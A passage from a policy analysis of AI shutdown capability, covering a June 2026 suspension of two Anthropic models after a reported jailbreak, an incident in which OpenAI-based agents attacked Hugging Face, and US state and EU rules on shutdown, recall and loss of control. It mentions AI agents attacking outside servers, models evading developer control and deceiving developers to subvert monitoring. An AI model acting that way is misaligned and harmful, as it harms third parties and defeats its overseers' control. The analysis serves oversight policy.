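An older model is the easiest replacement, but it may have the same defect. In the scenario with the hijacked requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour. The older model also needs enough servers. If a model that handles 40 percent of a company's requests stops and the company's other models take over, their load rises by two-thirds. The company can move the freed servers to the other models, but loading several hundred gigabytes of weights onto each server takes time, and customers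 notice the delay.

Shutdowns get harder as customers come to depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could have built anything on them. They worry that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model that is built into many other products.

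### Keeping or deleting the weights

After a shutdown, the developer must decide what to do with the weights. O'Brien and colleagues count "decommissioning" as a form of shutdown. It can mean deleting the model or physically destroying the equipment that holds it. Deletion is the only form that rules out a restart, if the developer finds every backup, but it also destroys the evidence and cannot be undone after a false alarm.

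For most incidents it is better to keep one encrypted copy of the weights offline, require two people to approve any use of it, and delete the other copies. Someone could still steal the remaining copy. If a model is so dangerous that this risk outweighs what investigators could learn from it, the developer should delete that copy too, but that decision can wait until the model has stopped running.

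### What an auditor could ask to see

An auditor who wanted to test a shutdown capability, which SB 1047's yearly audits did not expressly require, could ask for the following:

- The inventory, along with the cloud bills. The auditor can pick some busy servers at random and check whether the inventory correctly states what they are running.
- The name of the person who could order a shutdown tonight, and the document that gives her the authority. A phone call at 3 am would show whether the arrangement works.
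- Every contract under which someone else holds the weights, with the time limit for stopping them.
- The log of a recent drill, showing when someone gave the order and when each service answered its last request.
- The results of a test that moved real traffic to the fallback model.
- The rules for restarting, and a list of the people who can read the stored weights.

Developers will not want to interrupt a popular service for a drill. They could test one region at a time, or run the test when they retire an old model and have to stop its copies anyway. The developer would announce that the model is off, and the auditor would look for copies that are still running. This would take little extra work and would probably reveal a few running copies that the developer didn't expect.

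A drill on a retired model cannot show how a company responds to an unwelcome order to shut down a model that earns money. The best evidence of that so far is the suspension of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the Commerce Department restricted them. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

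The timeline below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later post, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The times of the two outage notices come from republished copies, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). All times are US Eastern.

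| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards | Axios |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials telephone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written order | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models | IsDown |
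| 9:26 pm | Amazon Web Services (AWS) posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |

#### Time allowed and time taken

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the written order arrived. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately, so it legally had no time to comply. Fortune (2026) also reported the 90 minutes, citing a source familiar with Anthropic who said the government had not previously told the company of any national security threat. An official gave Axios a different account, saying that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the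 model.

Anthropic posted its notice about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, and users had lost access about an hour after that. That is slow for a prepared technical shutdown, but the engineers may have needed only a small part of the time. The company also had to read the order, work out whether it could comply more narrowly and decide whether to comply at all. After officials told the company that controls were coming, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who argued with them. No published record shows how much of the time was spent on the decision and how much on the shutdown itself.

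The June case gives a rough upper limit for defining "promptly" in a statute. A large developer that disagreed with an order still withdrew a public model worldwide in under five hours on a Friday evening. A law could reasonably require developers to withdraw hosted models that quickly, and probably faster if the time were counted from the moment of decision.

#### Partner clouds

The partner clouds followed Anthropic's decision. According to Pingoru, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", and that other models still worked. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same announcement. AWS posted the announcement 36 minutes after Anthropic's notice, but neither company published when the last AWS customer lost access.

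On 30 June, Anthropic said it still had to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so all three had evidently stopped offering Fable 5. Anthropic planned to reopen its own services first and then restore access through the partners "as quickly as possible". A business that buys the model through a partner should therefore plan for a slightly longer interruption.

Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and sold access to the model, and its report of the jailbreak helped lead to the shutdown. It cooperated when Anthropic asked it to revoke access. A partner that wanted to keep a profitable model running might not, so the contract should settle in advance when a partner must revoke access.

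#### Use inside the company

The order also covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Axios reported that this affected the company immediately, because many of its foreign-born workers need access to its models. Anthropic said it had disabled the models for all users and customers, but did not say whether its American staff could still use them.

Some copies of Fable 5 probably kept running during the suspension. In that time Anthropic compared the model's behaviour with that of other models and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases but also wrongly flags more routine coding requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. All this would have been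 hard to do without running the model.

The suspension therefore probably would not have counted as a full shutdown under SB 1047. It was closer to what O'Brien and colleagues call full market removal, which was enough to satisfy an order about access by foreign nationals.

#### What users fell back on

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, confirmed that night that Anthropic's other models were still available, including Opus 4.8, its most capable model apart from the two it had suspended. The effect on customers depended on how their software chose a model. According to Claude Marketplaces, a site for users of Anthropic's products, new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while programs that requested Fable 5 by name got an error message. The State of AI, a news site, reported that sessions already in progress began to fail, and that teams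 that had spent the week building Fable 5 into automated work got errors.

So the fallback worked best for people using a chat window and worst for automated systems, which are also most likely to fail unnoticed. A business can protect itself by writing its software to try a second model when the first returns an error, and testing that the switch works.

IsDown (2026) lists "elevated errors" on Opus 4.8 from about 10 pm Eastern that evening, just as the last users were losing Fable 5. The extra traffic may have caused them, but the list gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had had similar errors earlier that week.

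The test was also easy in some ways. Fable 5 had been public for three days, about as long as Galactica was, and its users still had the model they had used the week before. An order to stop every recent Anthropic model, or a model that had been part of hospital software for a year, would have caused far more disruption.

#### Why everyone lost access

As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive called for a limit on one group of users, not a general shutdown. Such a limit is one of the milder corrections, but Anthropic had no way to check nationality, so it had to use the most drastic one and shut the models down for everyone.

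Checking users' nationality is hard. An internet address indicates only roughly where someone is, so a French citizen in Texas has a Texan address. When a business buys access, the developer knows the company but often not which employee is using the model. Mythos 5 had only a small group of partners, but it was shut off for all of them, presumably because some of their staff were foreign nationals too.

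*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people in case of a future order would be a large invasion of privacy for a small benefit. Approving organisations one at a time is more practical, and Mythos 5 began to return this way on 26 June. A developer could keep a list of organisations ready, with hospitals and power companies at the top, and agree with officials beforehand on what checks each organisation must run on its own staff.

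#### The legal basis

The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

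Whether the rules covered the models depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The weights fit the rules best because they are the actual technology. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. It might even keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
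- Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. That would justify blocking those outputs, and a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not work.
- Remote use of the model is the doubtful case. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

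If the order covered all access by foreign nationals, as Anthropic described, the government would have had to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to rely on. The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left the legal question open.

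A legislature that wants officials to be able to stop a hosted model should write a statute for that purpose, so that they don't have to rely on export law. The statute should specify whether an order covers the weights, certain outputs or all use of the model, because the developer has to do something different in each case.

#### Why the case does not apply to downloaded copies

Every step Anthropic took depended on control over the servers or on a partner's cooperation. It had not published the weights of either model, so it had no copies to shut down among people outside Anthropic and its partners. The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it doesn't show whether a developer can withdraw a model that others have downloaded.

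Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the same week as the order, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* by Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. Krikorian argued that an export control works only on "something that lives in one place". Anthropic later reported that Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, and could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed a hosted model while people could get the same help from a model that nobody could recall.

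Krikorian concluded that the shutdown had not made anyone safer. This overstates his evidence, because he conceded that other models had not been shown to match Mythos in general and that an export control can gain time. Still, before ordering a shutdown, officials should check whether a downloadable model can do the same thing. If one can, the order will mostly inconvenience the hosted model's customers.

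### Late detection in the Hugging Face intrusion

In June 2026, Anthropic knew exactly which models it had to stop. But when agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI did not know it had anything to stop until it traced the attack to those agents on 20 July. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three days later.

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began and a week after it ended. However good OpenAI's shutdown controls were, nobody there could have used them to stop the attack, because nobody knew at the time that the company's own agents were responsible. Cutting shutdown time from four hours to ten minutes makes little difference if it takes nine days to discover that a shutdown is necessary.

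A model in an internal test has no customers to complain when it misbehaves, as a public service would. The people most likely to notice are its victims, who may not know whose model it is. A developer therefore needs records that link traffic leaving its network to the specific copy of the model that produced it, kept long enough to answer questions that arrive weeks later. It also needs a contact point where an outside company can report an attack and reach someone who can search those records.

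Most shutdown drills would not test whether a developer can identify the right copy, because they begin with an order to stop a named model. An auditor could instead have a harmless test agent contact an outside server, then send the developer a complaint that gives only the server's address and the time. The auditor should measure the time from that first contact until the developer identifies and stops the right copy.

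## What state laws require since the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention the shutdown clause in his message vetoing SB 1047. He objected to regulating models by their cost and size, because smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a system, including whether it makes critical decisions, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

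The complaint about use applies to the shutdown duty, because the duty would have treated a harmless weather model the same as one that runs a power grid. But nothing in the message suggests that Newsom objected to developers having an off switch. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted its rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

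TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported that the state would convene experts to help it "develop workable guardrails". One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill's kill switch. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. Early in 2025 he started again with a much smaller bill, SB 53, which included two of SB 1047's less controversial parts, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, people largely expected him to add safety provisions once Newsom's experts had made their recommendations.

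The experts recommended more transparency and disclosure, and SB 53 adopted parts of their report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025 required safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports (California Legislature analysis, 2025). Newsom signed the bill that month and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois have since largely copied SB 53.

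### California's SB 53

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model or to state when it would do so, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

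A large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework," which takes the place of SB 1047's safety and security protocol. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. A shutdown plan would fit under either of these subjects, but a developer might well comply by promising only to investigate incidents and respond appropriately.

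thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the vetoed bill's safeguards as having a policy, telling the state what it is and then following it. SB 53 keeps that core. It leaves the contents of the policy largely to the developer, so the shutdown plan has become optional.

A developer that includes a shutdown plan in its framework has to follow it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework or for making a materially false statement about complying with it, such as claiming to have a shutdown system that does not exist. But the developer can drop the plan at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise as little as possible, although $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

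#### Reporting a loss of control

The framework must address catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

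A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped and spent a week on other companies' servers without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control. The developer might still have to report it under a separate provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Assuming the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, it was probably reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

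The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not cover whether the developer stopped the model or how long that took.

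#### Copies outside the developer's hands

SB 53 has no general rule about copies "controlled by a developer", so each duty has to be read separately to see which copies it covers. The security duty ends when the weights are released, because the framework only has to cover "unreleased" weights.

SB 53's reporting duty may reach further than SB 1047's, which covered only copies under the developer's control. SB 53 requires a report on any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a downloaded copy of an open-weight model caused a death, the developer would arguably have to report it within 15 days of finding out. It is less clear whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has heavily fine-tuned it, and SB 53 doesn't say how much fine-tuning would change that.

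Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the weights. But SB 53 lacks the vetoed bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. For open-weight models, losing that ban matters more than losing the shutdown clause, which would not have covered downloaded copies.

SB 53's only remedy against a developer that breaks these rules is a civil penalty, which the Attorney General must seek in court. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The Attorney General might be able to get an injunction under California's general unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but a court could hardly use an injunction to make a developer install a shutdown switch that SB 53 does not require.

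### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. SB 1047 inspired the bill, according to MultiState, but Bores left out the shutdown duty from the start. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a developer's safety and security protocol that covers safeguards, cybersecurity and testing but does not mention shutdown.

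The introduced bill contained something close to a shutdown order. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, so a court could have ordered a developer to stop using and offering a hosted model that turned out to be dangerous. But the developer would not have had to prepare for such an order, and might have needed days to carry it out.

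The incident reporting requirement was also broader than California's. A developer had 72 hours to report incidents such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, or the theft or escape of a model's weights. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to injure anyone. As in SB 1047, the cybersecurity rules applied only to models within the developer's control.

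A revised version from the New York State Senate added a requirement to test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". The text that both houses passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), kept this test, the deployment ban and the injunction, but dropped the yearly outside audit that the earlier versions had required.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but she had negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement took much of its text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. (The original was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March. On paper,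 New York may therefore have had a ban on dangerous deployment for about a week.)

The amended act, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) and in effect from 1 January 2027, has no shutdown duty, deployment ban or injunction. Its definition of a critical safety incident matches California's, so a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. As in California, the security duty covers only unreleased weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for any later one (previously $30 million).

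New York kept some stricter details. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large developer must also give a new office in the Department of Financial Services the names of three people the government can contact with questions. That could save time in an emergency, although the law doesn't require any of the three to have the authority to stop a model.

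The office can also make rules, a power that may matter more in the long run. It can require additional reports, expressly including "post-critical safety incident information", so it could ask developers whether they stopped the model and how quickly. It probably could not require a shutdown capability, because its rules can only implement the act's existing duties and add requirements to report or publish information. California gave no agency a comparable power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

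### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended one. The firm highlights outside audits, stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers and a ban on local AI regulation as distinctive features. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the duties as frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports, so SB 315 appears to have no shutdown duty either.

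Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that evades control, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) lists loss of control as a reportable incident, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer has 72 hours to report such an incident, as in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the states' deadlines).

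From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also have a yearly audit by an independent third party. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls this requirement a first, since neither California nor New York has one. That is true only of enacted laws, because SB 1047 and the early versions of the RAISE Act also included yearly audits.

If a developer commits to a shutdown capability in its framework, the auditor can ask to see it work; otherwise, the auditor has little to test against. The public will see only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report.

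Cities and counties can do little to impose shutdown requirements of their own. Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state, and California's SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

A developer that loses control of a model may have to tell officials within days, but none of these three laws appears to require it to turn the model off. The table compares the laws with the earlier versions of the RAISE Act.

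| | SB 53 | RAISE, introduced | RAISE, passed | RAISE, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut down | No | No | No | No | Apparently not |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| When a loss of control is reportable | Death or injury | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Death or injury | Death or injury |
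| Normal deadline for the report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana legislators considered placing a shutdown duty on the organisation that uses an AI system rather than on the company that developed it. The duty was part of a bill that mostly limits regulation by protecting people's right to own and use computing resources. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in January 2025.

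As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied where an AI system controlled critical infrastructure. The "deployer", meaning whoever used the system, had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer also had to keep, test and annually review a plan for running the facility without AI. When "enacting a full shutdown", the deployer had to consider, "as appropriate", disruptions to critical infrastructure. This wording is very close to SB 1047's.

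This version largely avoided the problem of copies. If a water company runs its pumps with a downloaded open-weight model, the developer cannot stop that copy, but the company can disconnect it from the pumps, no matter who trained the model, whether somebody fine-tuned it or how many other copies exist. The duty is also consistent with Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, because it depends on what the AI is used for and not on its size. But it protects only the facility that has the switch, so it would not stop a copy elsewhere from attacking the water company over the internet.

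The Montana Legislature amended the bill to replace the shutdown duty with a duty to write a risk management policy, and the governor signed the amended bill on 16 April 2025. Under the enacted text, the deployer must write the policy "after deploying the system", and the policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised standard, such as "ISO/IEC 4200" (apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001). The codified section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), sets no deadline and does not require the deployer to test the policy or carry it out.

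The amendments also narrowed the act's coverage to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. They exclude technology that communicates in natural language to answer questions or generate content, if it has an acceptable use policy against unlawful content. A power company that put a general-purpose chatbot model in charge of its equipment could argue that it doesn't even need the policy.

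Montana's act allows government restrictions on computing only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the enacted text instead lists the development of a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a state agency or city could still defend a future shutdown rule, though this may be harder now that shutdown is not a listed example.

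Montana dropped the shutdown duty from its bill before enactment, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still gives the bill's title as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Anyone who relies on that title will wrongly think the duty became law.

### Why shutdown dropped out

One explanation is that only disclosure requirements could pass. MultiState's account of Wiener's return supports this, as he began with the least controversial parts of SB 1047 and waited for the governor's experts before adding more. Events in New York also support it. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance warned developers would probably not offer advanced models in the state if the RAISE Act became law. The act then lost its strongest provisions in negotiations with the governor.

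The other explanation is that legislators thought a shutdown mandate unnecessary or misdirected. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting. On that view, the state needed to see what companies were doing before it told them what to build. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology". Newsom's veto message supports the idea that SB 1047 was misdirected, but he objected to the whole bill. Neither the findings nor the message discusses shutdown, so applying this explanation to the shutdown clause takes some inference.

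Political caution explains most of what happened, but not why Bores originally left a shutdown requirement out of the RAISE Act. His first version had a deployment ban, yearly audits and penalties of up to 15 percent of computing costs. A sponsor who mainly wanted the bill to pass easily would have cut those before cutting a shutdown requirement, which most developers of hosted models could meet at modest cost. Perhaps he thought the kill switch had caused more trouble in California than it was worth, or that a ban backed by an injunction would do the same job. If he was relying on the ban, the amended act removed that substitute too.

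## Stop functions, withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have a stop function that the people using them can operate, a duty much like the one Montana dropped from its bill. The Act also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. An AI system is a working product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks and is usually built into such products. If one company builds a high-risk system on a model that another company trained, each company has its own duties.

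### The stop function in high-risk systems

A system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, which cover products such as medical devices and lifts.

Paragraph 4(e) of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that whoever oversees a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". For a system that controls water pumps, a safe state might mean that the pumps keep turning at their last setting while a person takes over. SB 1047 only required developers to take into account the disruption a shutdown could cause. The EU rule applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the maker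 of the hiring program could probably meet it by letting users close the program.

Under the Act, the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market, must plan for the stop function. It can build the function in or specify measures for its customers to set up. The customer is usually the "deployer", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The people who would stop the system normally work for the deployer.

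Each copy of the system therefore has its own stop function. If a hundred water companies run the same pump controller on their own servers, there are a hundred stop buttons, and each works without the developer's cooperation.

A software firm that builds such a pump controller on downloaded open weights is the system's provider and must give its customers the stop function, even though it did not train the original model.

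According to the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a system should where appropriate have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it should have the training and authority they need. Such constraints matter if a model might resist being switched off. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage.

Article 14 gives people the means to stop a system but does not require them to stop it. Article 26 partly fills that gap by requiring a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

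Like Montana's original proposal, the stop function does nothing about a copy that somebody else is using for an attack.

### Withdrawing and recalling a high-risk system

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system poses a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

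A provider can choose among these measures, so a missing document would presumably lead to a correction rather than a recall. But national authorities can order a withdrawal or recall under Article 79.

Article 3 defines a withdrawal as a measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a measure still counts as a recall if half the deployers ignore it. This makes the duty to inform deployers important, because they have the stop buttons. A provider that cannot reach a system on a customer's isolated network can still tell the customer to halt it.

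None of these requirements applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the provider's duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The same dates apply to the stop function. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, explaining that delays in technical standards and in setting up national enforcement bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

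### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measures from a provider, which here means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market:

- steps to comply with the general duties for such models, such as documentation
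- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it

The most drastic measures have the loosest condition. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request risk reduction under the second item, but it can request a recall wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence that a recall was necessary.

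The European Commission can enforce its requests with fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. At a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than SB 1047's penalties based on computing costs would normally have allowed.

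But a fine does not stop a model from running. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to do so. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that expected to win in court might keep its model running in the meantime.

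In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, but there must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. This is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency shutdown order, although the regulation mentions only stopping supply, not copies people already have.

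The legal basis for these interim orders may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation partly under Article 101(6), which lets it set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings over fines. A provider could argue that a power to take a model off the market is more than a procedural arrangement, and that only the EU's legislature could create such a power.

The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and plans to use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue under Article 93, and the Commission can make them binding. A provider could usefully commit to building and testing a shutdown system, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not expressly require one.

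### What recalling a model could mean

Article 93 refers to withdrawing or recalling "the model", but Article 3 defines both words only for AI systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments left those definitions unchanged. The definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" do cover models as well as systems. The Act is therefore fairly clear about what restricting a model's supply means, but less clear about recalling one.

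A court would probably read "model" in place of "system". That reading works well for withdrawal, which would mean the developer stops offering the model. Recalling a hosted model would mean cutting off existing users, since they have nothing to return.

The substitution works less well for weights that others have downloaded. The definition of a recall covers what a provider has made available "to deployers", and a hobbyist who runs a model at home is not a deployer. Strictly speaking, a firm that builds the model into a product but doesn't use that product itself is not a deployer either. A court would probably include the firm, since a recall that skipped the main business customers would be nearly useless. It is less clear how a court would treat the hobbyist.

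A recall also seems to leave out the developer's own copies, because it concerns copies the developer has supplied to others. A developer could recall a model from every customer and keep running it for research, much as Anthropic probably did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

The European Commission may have another way to deal with internal copies. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains when a model counts as placed on the market because its developer has built it into its own system. Under Article 3, that system can be for the developer's "own use in the Union". The document exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

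If the Act covers such an internal system, the Commission could evaluate the model under *Article 92* and then request that the developer reduce the risk, possibly by switching the system off. If the evaluation requires it, the implementing regulation gives inspectors the same access as the developer's employees, including to the weights and the machines that host them. Inspectors could therefore check the developer's list of running copies themselves.

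Withdrawal is also limited to the EU, because the definitions refer to the EU market. A developer could presumably comply by cutting off users in the EU while continuing to serve everyone else. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown had no such limit. Blocking users by location is easier than checking their nationality, which Anthropic could not do, but users can hide their location.

### Recall applied to open weights

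The Act treats some open-weight models more leniently. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply if the model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm on a large scale.

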